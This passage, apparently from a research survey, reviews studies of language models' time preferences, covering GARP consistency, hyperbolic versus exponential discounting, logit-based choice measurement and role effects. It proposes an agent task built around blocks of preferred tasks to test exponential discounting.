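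For every agent, the evaluator would record the verdict, whether the bounds contain γ, and how wide they are. The width matters because bounds from 0 to 1 always contain γ. Twenty agents of each kind give only a rough error rate. If 19 of 20 exponential agents pass, the true pass rate could be from about 75% to nearly 100%.

The evaluator can also use the trained exponential agents, instead of simulated ones, to set a tolerance for error. The evaluator reruns the test, allowing prices to change just enough for 95% of the exponential agents to pass, and counts how many hyperbolic agents still fail. The evaluator should set the tolerance with half of the agents and measure the error rates with the other half, because using the same agents for both could make the test look more accurate than it is.

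## What has been measured in language models

No published study appears to have run the exponential test on an AI system's choices. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reviews consistency tests for language models and notes that the corresponding test for choice under uncertainty appears to be missing too. Researchers have tested whether models' budget choices satisfy GARP, or have asked models to choose between money now and money later and fitted a discount function to the answers. An evaluator could run the exponential test on some of those answers, but others came from questions that could not reveal the form of discounting, whatever the model chose.

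### GARP tests

The first of these experiments, reported in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers told GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, that it was "a human decision maker". In each of 25 budgets with random prices, they gave it 100 points to divide between a payment today and one a month later. They repeated the series 100 times. For comparison, 347 Americans did the same kinds of task.

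The budget lines in this experiment crossed, so choices could violate GARP, which is impossible in a typical convex time budget experiment. GPT-3.5 satisfied GARP in 89 of the 100 runs, while 99.9% of random choosers violated it. GPT-3.5's average CCEI was 0.997, compared with 0.985 for the human participants.

The result depended heavily on presentation. When Chen and colleagues stated each price as points per unit instead of units per point, the average fell to 0.884, although the budgets were the same. It fell to 0.908 when they offered 11 options along each budget line instead of allowing any division. Human subjects also became less consistent, but the drop was smaller.

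Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 fell back on even splits, which are common in text about sharing, when the wording was unfamiliar. But consistently splitting evenly would not have lowered its score. An agent that always spends 50 points on each date acts exactly as if it had utility log x and δ = 1, so it satisfies GARP and would pass the EDU test with an infinite horizon. If GPT-3.5 did fall back on even splits, it did so inconsistently.

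Even the consistent answers may have come from a rule for dividing points rather than an attitude to time. Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 similar budgets in three other settings and fitted essentially the same formula to each, with a weight on each item and utility that depends on a power of the amount.

| Points divided between | GPT-3.5: weight on the first | GPT-3.5: power | People: weight on the first | People: power |
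|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today and next month | 0.504 | 0.466 | 0.513 | 0.981 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.501 | 0.491 | 0.583 | 0.386 |
| Oneself and someone else | 0.512 | 0.520 | 0.735 | 0.330 |
| The better and the worse outcome of a risk | 0.508 | 0.488 | 0.618 | 0.335 |

The estimates vary widely across settings for people but vary little for GPT-3.5. The model's choices between rewards today and next month were similar to its choices between meat and tomatoes.

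Taken at face value, its weights imply that a payment keeps 0.496/0.504, or about 98%, of its value over a month, compared with 95% for the people. The choices involve only one delay, so they can't show whether a payment would lose another 2% over a second month. The linear program could still test whether the choices fit a single concave utility function for both dates, with a weight of at most 1 on the later date, which is a stricter condition than GARP.

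*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar scores for newer models. GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models averaged between 0.953 and 1, but the choices concerned only risk and sharing with others.

### Discount curves fitted to answers about money

The best-known claim about language models' time preferences is that they discount hyperbolically. It comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025). The researchers offered models a choice between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times that amount after 1 to 60 months. They estimated the delayed amount at which each model was indifferent, then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to the results. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the hyperbolic curve fitted closely and the exponential one poorly. The hyperbolic fit also improved as models got larger.

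This conclusion assumes that utility is linear in money. The same $1,000 appears in every question, and Dziewulski proved that answers to such a list can't identify the form of discounting if utility is unknown. Suppose a model is indifferent between $1,000 now, $2,200 in 12 months and $7,000 in 60 months. With linear utility, this is hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.1 per month. But an exponential discounter with δ = 0.98 per month would give the same answers if $2,200 had 1.27 times the utility of $1,000, and $7,000 had 3.36 times.

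Requiring concave utility would help a little. It would rule out the utility function in this example, in which each extra dollar adds more utility between $2,200 and $7,000 than between $1,000 and $2,200. But the closer δ is to 1, the smaller the departure from concavity needs to be. For δ = 0.999, marginal utility has to rise by only about 6% between $1,000 and $7,000 to reproduce the whole hyperbolic curve, which is probably too little to detect in estimated indifference points.

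*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) varied both the delay and the premium for waiting, and fitted a formula in which the log-odds of waiting depend linearly on each. Its main model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, with step-by-step reasoning switched on. The premium needed for this model to wait fell as the delay grew. An agent like this might choose 100 now over 110 at step 10, yet choose 110 at step 20 over 100 now. Those choices would imply that it prefers 110 at step 20 to 110 at step 10, which fails even the test that allows any falling discount function. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the premium rose with the delay, as expected, though the model discounted short delays only weakly.

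The formula that Tak and colleagues fitted can't distinguish exponential from hyperbolic discounting. In their formula, the premium at which a model is indifferent between the earlier and later rewards changes linearly with the delay. With linear utility and an immediate alternative, that premium is exactly k times the delay for a hyperbolic chooser, but δ^(−delay) − 1, which curves upwards, for an exponential chooser. The raw choices might distinguish the two if the amounts or start dates vary enough.

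Two other studies had opposite results on whether models are more patient than people. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model tested discounted more steeply than people over delays from one month to 50 years. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues gave models a standard 27-question test of human patience and found a k below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, a reward loses half its value after more than 200 days for the models and after about 77 days for people.

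Both studies assume hyperbolic discounting with linear utility. They used different models, but the range of delays could matter as much. If an agent does not discount hyperbolically, its estimated k depends on the delays in the questions. An exponential agent with δ = 0.998 per day appears to have a k of 0.002 over 30 days and 0.41 over ten years.

The 27-question list is also of little use for the exponential test, because nearly all sensible answers to such a list pass, as Dziewulski found.

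Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models a list of eight choices between about 20 cents in one week and a similar or larger sum in four weeks. Each model stated only the row at which it would first switch to the later payment. Because each answer was a single row, any answer fits exponential discounting. The list also limited the estimated discount factors to between 0.62 and 0.95, so a much more patient model would still score 0.95. Some models gave the same answer in every trial, while others' answers varied so widely that Mazyaki and colleagues compare those models to random number generators.

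The most useful set of questions for an exponential test comes from *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026), which describes a way to make a model's advice more or less patient by altering its internal activations. To measure that effect, the study used questions in which a user asks whether to take one sum now or a larger one later. The questions combine 12 delays, 8 ratios between the sums and 8 overall scales, for a total of 768 in each condition. Because the scale varies, a sum that is delayed in one question can be immediate in another, which makes an exponential test possible even though the earlier payment is always immediate.

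Suppose a model gives these three answers:

- It takes $100 now over $195 in 12 months.
- It takes $195 now over $380 in 12 months.
- It takes $350 in 24 months over $100 now.

For an exponential discounter, the first two answers imply u(100) ≥ δ^12·u(195) ≥ δ^24·u(380), and the third implies δ^24·u(350) ≥ u(100). Combining these gives u(350) ≥ u(380), so no exponential discounter that prefers more money to less could give all three answers. A hyperbolic discounter with linear utility and k = 1/12 per month would give all three.

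Shifting both dates is a more direct test. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes such a test, offering a model a smaller sooner reward and a larger later one, and then the same pair much further in the future. The model answers on a seven-point scale. This could remove an ambiguity in plain choices, where an indifferent model has to pick one of the rewards. On the scale it can pick the midpoint, so a switch from one side to the other is a strict preference reversal.

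### Newer models

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on leading models, covering releases from May 2024 to November 2025. In its patience test, a model chooses for a user between money now and more money later, at several delays. The paper scores each model on its patience, the consistency of its answers, and its competence at a similar task with one clear objective. Most of the recent models scored high on consistency and competence, and their patience scores changed very little across 36 variants of the prompt. Newer models may therefore be less sensitive to wording than GPT-3.5 was, at least in simple choices between two sums.

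No discounting experiment appears to cover the leading models released since the summer of 2026. The table compares the studies that used questions about delayed money. "Form only" means that an evaluator could test whether discounting is exponential but, because each option is a single reward, could not bound δ or the horizon without knowing the utility function.

| Study | Models | Choices and delays | Utility or formula assumed | Result | Could the data support the exponential test? |
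|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 25 budgets, one delay | none for GARP; power utility for estimates | high GARP score, sensitive to wording | no, one delay |
| *LLM economicus?* | models available in 2024 | delayed sums and their immediate equivalents, 1 month to 50 years | linear utility, hyperbolic | steeper discounting than people | form only, if the sums overlap |
| *Utility Engineering* | GPT-4o and others | $1,000 now or a later sum, 1 to 60 months | linear utility, exponential and hyperbolic | hyperbolic fits better, especially in larger models | hardly, one option never changes |
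| Mazyaki and colleagues | 12 models | eight-row list, one delay | a single discount factor | instructions strongly moved two models | no, one delay and one answer |
| Tak and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and 8B | pairs, many delays | log-odds linear in delay and premium | the smaller model asks less for longer delays | form only, if sums or start dates vary enough |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | small Qwen3 models | 27 pairs | linear utility, hyperbolic | flatter discounting than people | barely, nearly all sensible answers pass |
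| *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3* | Qwen3 | 768 requests for advice, 12 delays | no discount function | steering changes the advice | form only |
| Fish and colleagues | leading models of 2024 and 2025 | pairs, several delays | one patience score | recent models answer consistently | form only, if the sums overlap |

### Token probabilities as choice data

A language model's written answer hides how close the decision was. Before each token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce. If the tokens A and B stand for two options, the probabilities satisfy

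P(A)/P(B) = exp((logit of A − logit of B)/τ),

where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this rule is exactly a random utility model, with the logits as utilities and the temperature as the size of the random shocks. An economist has to estimate utilities from people's choices, whereas anyone with access to a model's logits can read them directly.

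Buchanan and Foster used this method to measure attitudes to risk in 12 models and found that all of them were risk averse. They did not study delay, but the method would suit discounting experiments. A logit gap between "100 now" and "110 at step 1" shows which option the model favours and whether the preference is strict, which a plain choice does not show. The gap is also more informative than the share of answers, which changes with temperature even when the model's ranking stays the same. For example, a gap of 1 gives the favoured option 73% of the answers at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5.

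The gap can also reflect things other than the two options being compared. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option to another position in the list changed the value models attached to it, and that adding a clearly inferior third option changed the strength of preference between the other two. The models' rankings were fairly stable, so these effects mattered mostly near indifference, which is where an evaluator looks for switching points.

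Asking each question in both orders removes the simplest kind of position effect. Suppose a model picks the later reward 80% of the time when it is listed first and 40% when it is listed second. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41. If being listed first adds the same amount to either option's log-odds, the position effect cancels in the average, 0.49, which corresponds to picking the later reward 62% of the time.

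When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of its final token depends on the reasoning it has just produced, so forcing an immediate answer doesn't measure how it chooses after reasoning. Tak and colleagues found that models satisfied the axioms of expected utility more often when they reasoned first. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more present-biased and an 8-billion-parameter one more patient. The evaluator should therefore let the model reason as it would in use and sample its answers repeatedly. Repeated sampling is also the only option when a company keeps the logits private.

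### Consistency as a training signal

Andrews proposes using revealed-preference axioms to train models as well as to evaluate them. A program can generate any number of budgets, collect the model's choices and compute a penalty for inconsistency, without humans labeling the right answers. If the penalty is zero, no further test of the same choices could show that they violate the kind of rationality the axioms define.

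A training penalty should change smoothly as the choices improve. Andrews points out that the smallest price change that restores a fit stays constant until two amounts swap places, because it depends only on the order of the amounts. For choice under uncertainty, he suggests counting a comparison between two amounts only if the larger one, multiplied by a number e below 1, still exceeds the smaller. The index is the largest e at which the axiom holds, and the penalty is 1 − e.

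The same index applies to SAR-EDU. In the earlier failing example, with amounts of 60 and 44 in one choice and 40 and 63 in the other, pairing 63 with 44 and 60 with 40 violates the axiom. The violation disappears once e falls to 44/63, so the index is about 0.70 and the penalty about 0.30. For the agent with δ = 0.9 that misplaced one token out of 100, the penalty is about 0.007.

A penalty of this kind would not determine the model's horizon, because every δ up to 1 gives a penalty of zero, as does splitting points evenly. Andrews stresses more generally that a perfectly coherent model can have terrible goals. A developer who wanted a particular horizon would have to train for it separately. Buchanan and Foster did this for risk by fine-tuning an open model until its choices closely matched a chosen level of risk aversion, and the same approach might work for a chosen δ.

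### Statements and acts

A model that picks $1,000 now receives no money, so whether its answer matters depends on how people will use it. If a user asks whether to take a sum now or later, the model's only role is to give advice, and a consistent pattern in that advice affects what users do. The stable scores that Fish and colleagues report are good evidence about a model used this way.

A language model's advice is weaker evidence about an agent that must itself give something up. Treating advice as a preference can also produce odd results. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), a household that followed a language model's saving advice exactly would appear to have a discount factor of 1.034, as if it cared more about later years than about the present. The advice rested on simple rules for saving and withdrawing, and recommended spending closely tracked income. A standard economic model reproduces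 those rules only with a discount factor of 1.034, so the EDU test, which caps the discount factor δ at 1, might reject them.

Researchers have also given models choices with consequences, though without delays. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty leading models chose between pairs of tasks and then had to carry out the one they picked. The models tended to favour explaining concepts and troubleshooting. The more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

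Attaching consequences to choices helps only if those consequences matter to the model. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) reports experiments in which Claude models moved between virtual rooms containing letters on different themes, with coins to gain or lose. When the theme they had previously favoured cost them coins, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 still chose it about a quarter of the time. The researchers take this as a sign of real preference, but concede that it is unclear what coins mean to the models. A discounting experiment with coins would have the same problem, because a model that doesn't value coins has no reason to prefer getting them sooner.

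### Whose preferences the answers express

Even when a model's choice has consequences, it may reflect someone else's preferences. Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that it was a human, and Fish and colleagues asked models to choose for a user. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) puts the discount factor in the prompt and distinguishes it from the rate at which the agent's employer actually loses by waiting. An agent that followed its prompt perfectly would show the prompted factor in every test.

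Experiments by Mazyaki and colleagues support the view that some models are playing a role when they answer. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini became much more patient when told to be future-oriented and much less patient when told to be present-oriented. Both also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient in a disaster scenario. They gave patient answers when told to act as an AI, which could reflect their own preference or their idea of how an AI should choose. Other models barely responded to these roles, and GPT-4o sometimes shifted in the opposite direction from the one expected.

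A model's answers without an assigned role may not show preferences of its own, even if they survive rewording, as those of recent models mostly do. The model may have learned to answer that way from human writing or from training to be a helpful adviser, and a learned character can be just as stable as a deeper preference. The distinction may not matter much for predicting behaviour, since an evaluator can test the agent in the role it will have in use. Andrews recommends keeping to one role within each set of questions, because answers given as a forecaster need not agree with those given as a shopper. Rawat likewise treats such tests as diagnostics for a given prompt, model version and subject, not as proof of a stable utility function.

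### Discounting or interest

Money raises a further problem because people can save and borrow it. Suppose the interest rate is 5% a year and someone can have $1,000 now or $1,100 in a year. Even a very impatient person should wait, since they can borrow $1,000 today, repay $1,050 from the $1,100 and keep $50. If a model reasons this way, its answers reflect the interest rate it assumes rather than its discount factor.

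Such a model would pass the exponential test. Compound interest at 5% gives annual weights of 1/1.05, 1/1.05² and so on, which is exponential discounting with δ ≈ 0.952 and a horizon of 21 years. That horizon would come from the interest rate, so an evaluator couldn't use it to infer how long the agent would wait for a reward it can't borrow against.

GPT-4o's hyperbolic fit in *Utility Engineering* might come partly from the model calculating simple interest instead of compound interest. At a simple interest rate of k per period, $1,000 grows to 1,000·(1 + kt) after t periods, so a payment at time t is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its face value today, which is the hyperbolic discount function. A model that calculated present values this way would look like a perfect hyperbolic discounter. The published curve can't show whether GPT-4o did this, though the model's written reasoning might offer a clue.

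Some evidence counts against the interest explanation. Anyone who can reinvest freely should put their whole budget on whichever date has the higher present value, but GPT-3.5 usually divided its points between dates. *LLM economicus?* describes the models it tested as far from rational because they discounted so steeply, though it acknowledges that the rational discount rate depends on interest rates. Neither result covers newer models, which are much better at arithmetic. Most of the recent models that Fish and colleagues tested did well when told an interest rate and asked to maximise money, so they can do the calculation, but this doesn't show whether they do it unprompted.

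### An agent task that could separate the readings

The task needs a reward that the model values, that arrives during the episode, and that it can't save, lend or exchange. Tasks the model likes are a good candidate. The evaluator would first find one kind of task that the model reliably chooses over another, as in *AI Revealed Preferences*. The evaluator should also check that the model will do some extra dull work to get the preferred kind, and that it chooses that kind less often as the amount of dull work required increases. Otherwise the reward has the same problem as the coins.

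The agent then works for 60 rounds, doing one task per round. The tasks are dull by default, but at the start the agent can choose to have preferred tasks in either rounds 1 to 5 or rounds 6 to 40. The utility of one preferred task cancels out, as with the earlier blocks of equal rewards, so an exponential discounter chooses the later block if its δ is above about 0.87. If the blocks are instead rounds 1 to 10 and rounds 11 to 40, the threshold rises to about 0.94. An agent that waits in the first case but not the second has a horizon between about 8 and 17 rounds.

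Shifting both blocks 20 rounds later tests whether discounting is exponential. An exponential discounter that chooses rounds 1 to 10 over rounds 11 to 40 should also choose rounds 21 to 30 over rounds 31 to 60. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 chooses the earlier block before the shift but switches to the later block after it.

The evaluator would give the same choices to fresh copies of the model under different conditions:

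| What changes | What would favour each reading |
|---|---|
| Some copies carry out the tasks they chose; others only say what they would choose | Matching answers suggest that statements predict acts. If they differ, surveys about money are a poor guide to agents. |
| Some copies have no role; others answer as a typical person, or choose for a user who wants results soon | If the answers without a role match those for a typical person and not the others, the model may be imitating people. |
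| The reward is money, and the prompt gives an interest rate of 5% or 20% | If the model needs $1,050 and then $1,200 to give up $1,000 for a year, it is calculating. If the rate makes no difference, it isn't using the rate it was given. |

Tests should compare delayed amounts of money as well as delayed blocks of tasks. A model whose choices over dollars track the interest rate, but which still prefers to get blocks of tasks sooner, would be calculating returns on the money and discounting only the tasks.

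A model might also count the preferred tasks and ignore when they arrive, which would look like extreme patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a test that can detect this, giving models a deadline of one to five years and a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, which would arrive too late to count. Qwen3-4B chose the late sum about half the time, depending largely on the order of the options. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family, avoided the late sum at least 95% of the time. Some smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines. In the 60-round task, the evaluator can identify a model that ignores dates by checking whether it accepts a long block that starts in round 61.

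The agent should first complete some practice rounds in which the promised tasks arrive on time, so that doubt about whether they will arrive isn't mistaken for impatience.

Testing whether the agent keeps to its plans requires one more choice. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) comes close with a task that, unlike the surveys, extends over many steps. At each of 20 steps, a model can claim 1 unit and stop, or continue towards 2 units at the end. An exponential discounter with linear utility continues at the first step if δ is above about 0.966. An exponential, hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic discounter that continues once has even more reason to continue at the next step, because the 2 units are closer and the 1 unit is no larger. All of them claim at the first step or never, so a claim at step 12 has some cause other than the shape of the discount function, such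 as chance or the growing text in the model's context.

An evaluator can catch the reversals that hyperbolic discounting does predict only if the smaller reward is also in the future when the agent makes its plan. In the 60-round task, the evaluator can ask the agent at the start to choose between rounds 21 to 30 and rounds 31 to 60, then offer the same choice again just before round 21. The hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.2 first plans to wait for the longer block, but it switches to the earlier ten tasks if it now measures delay from round 21.
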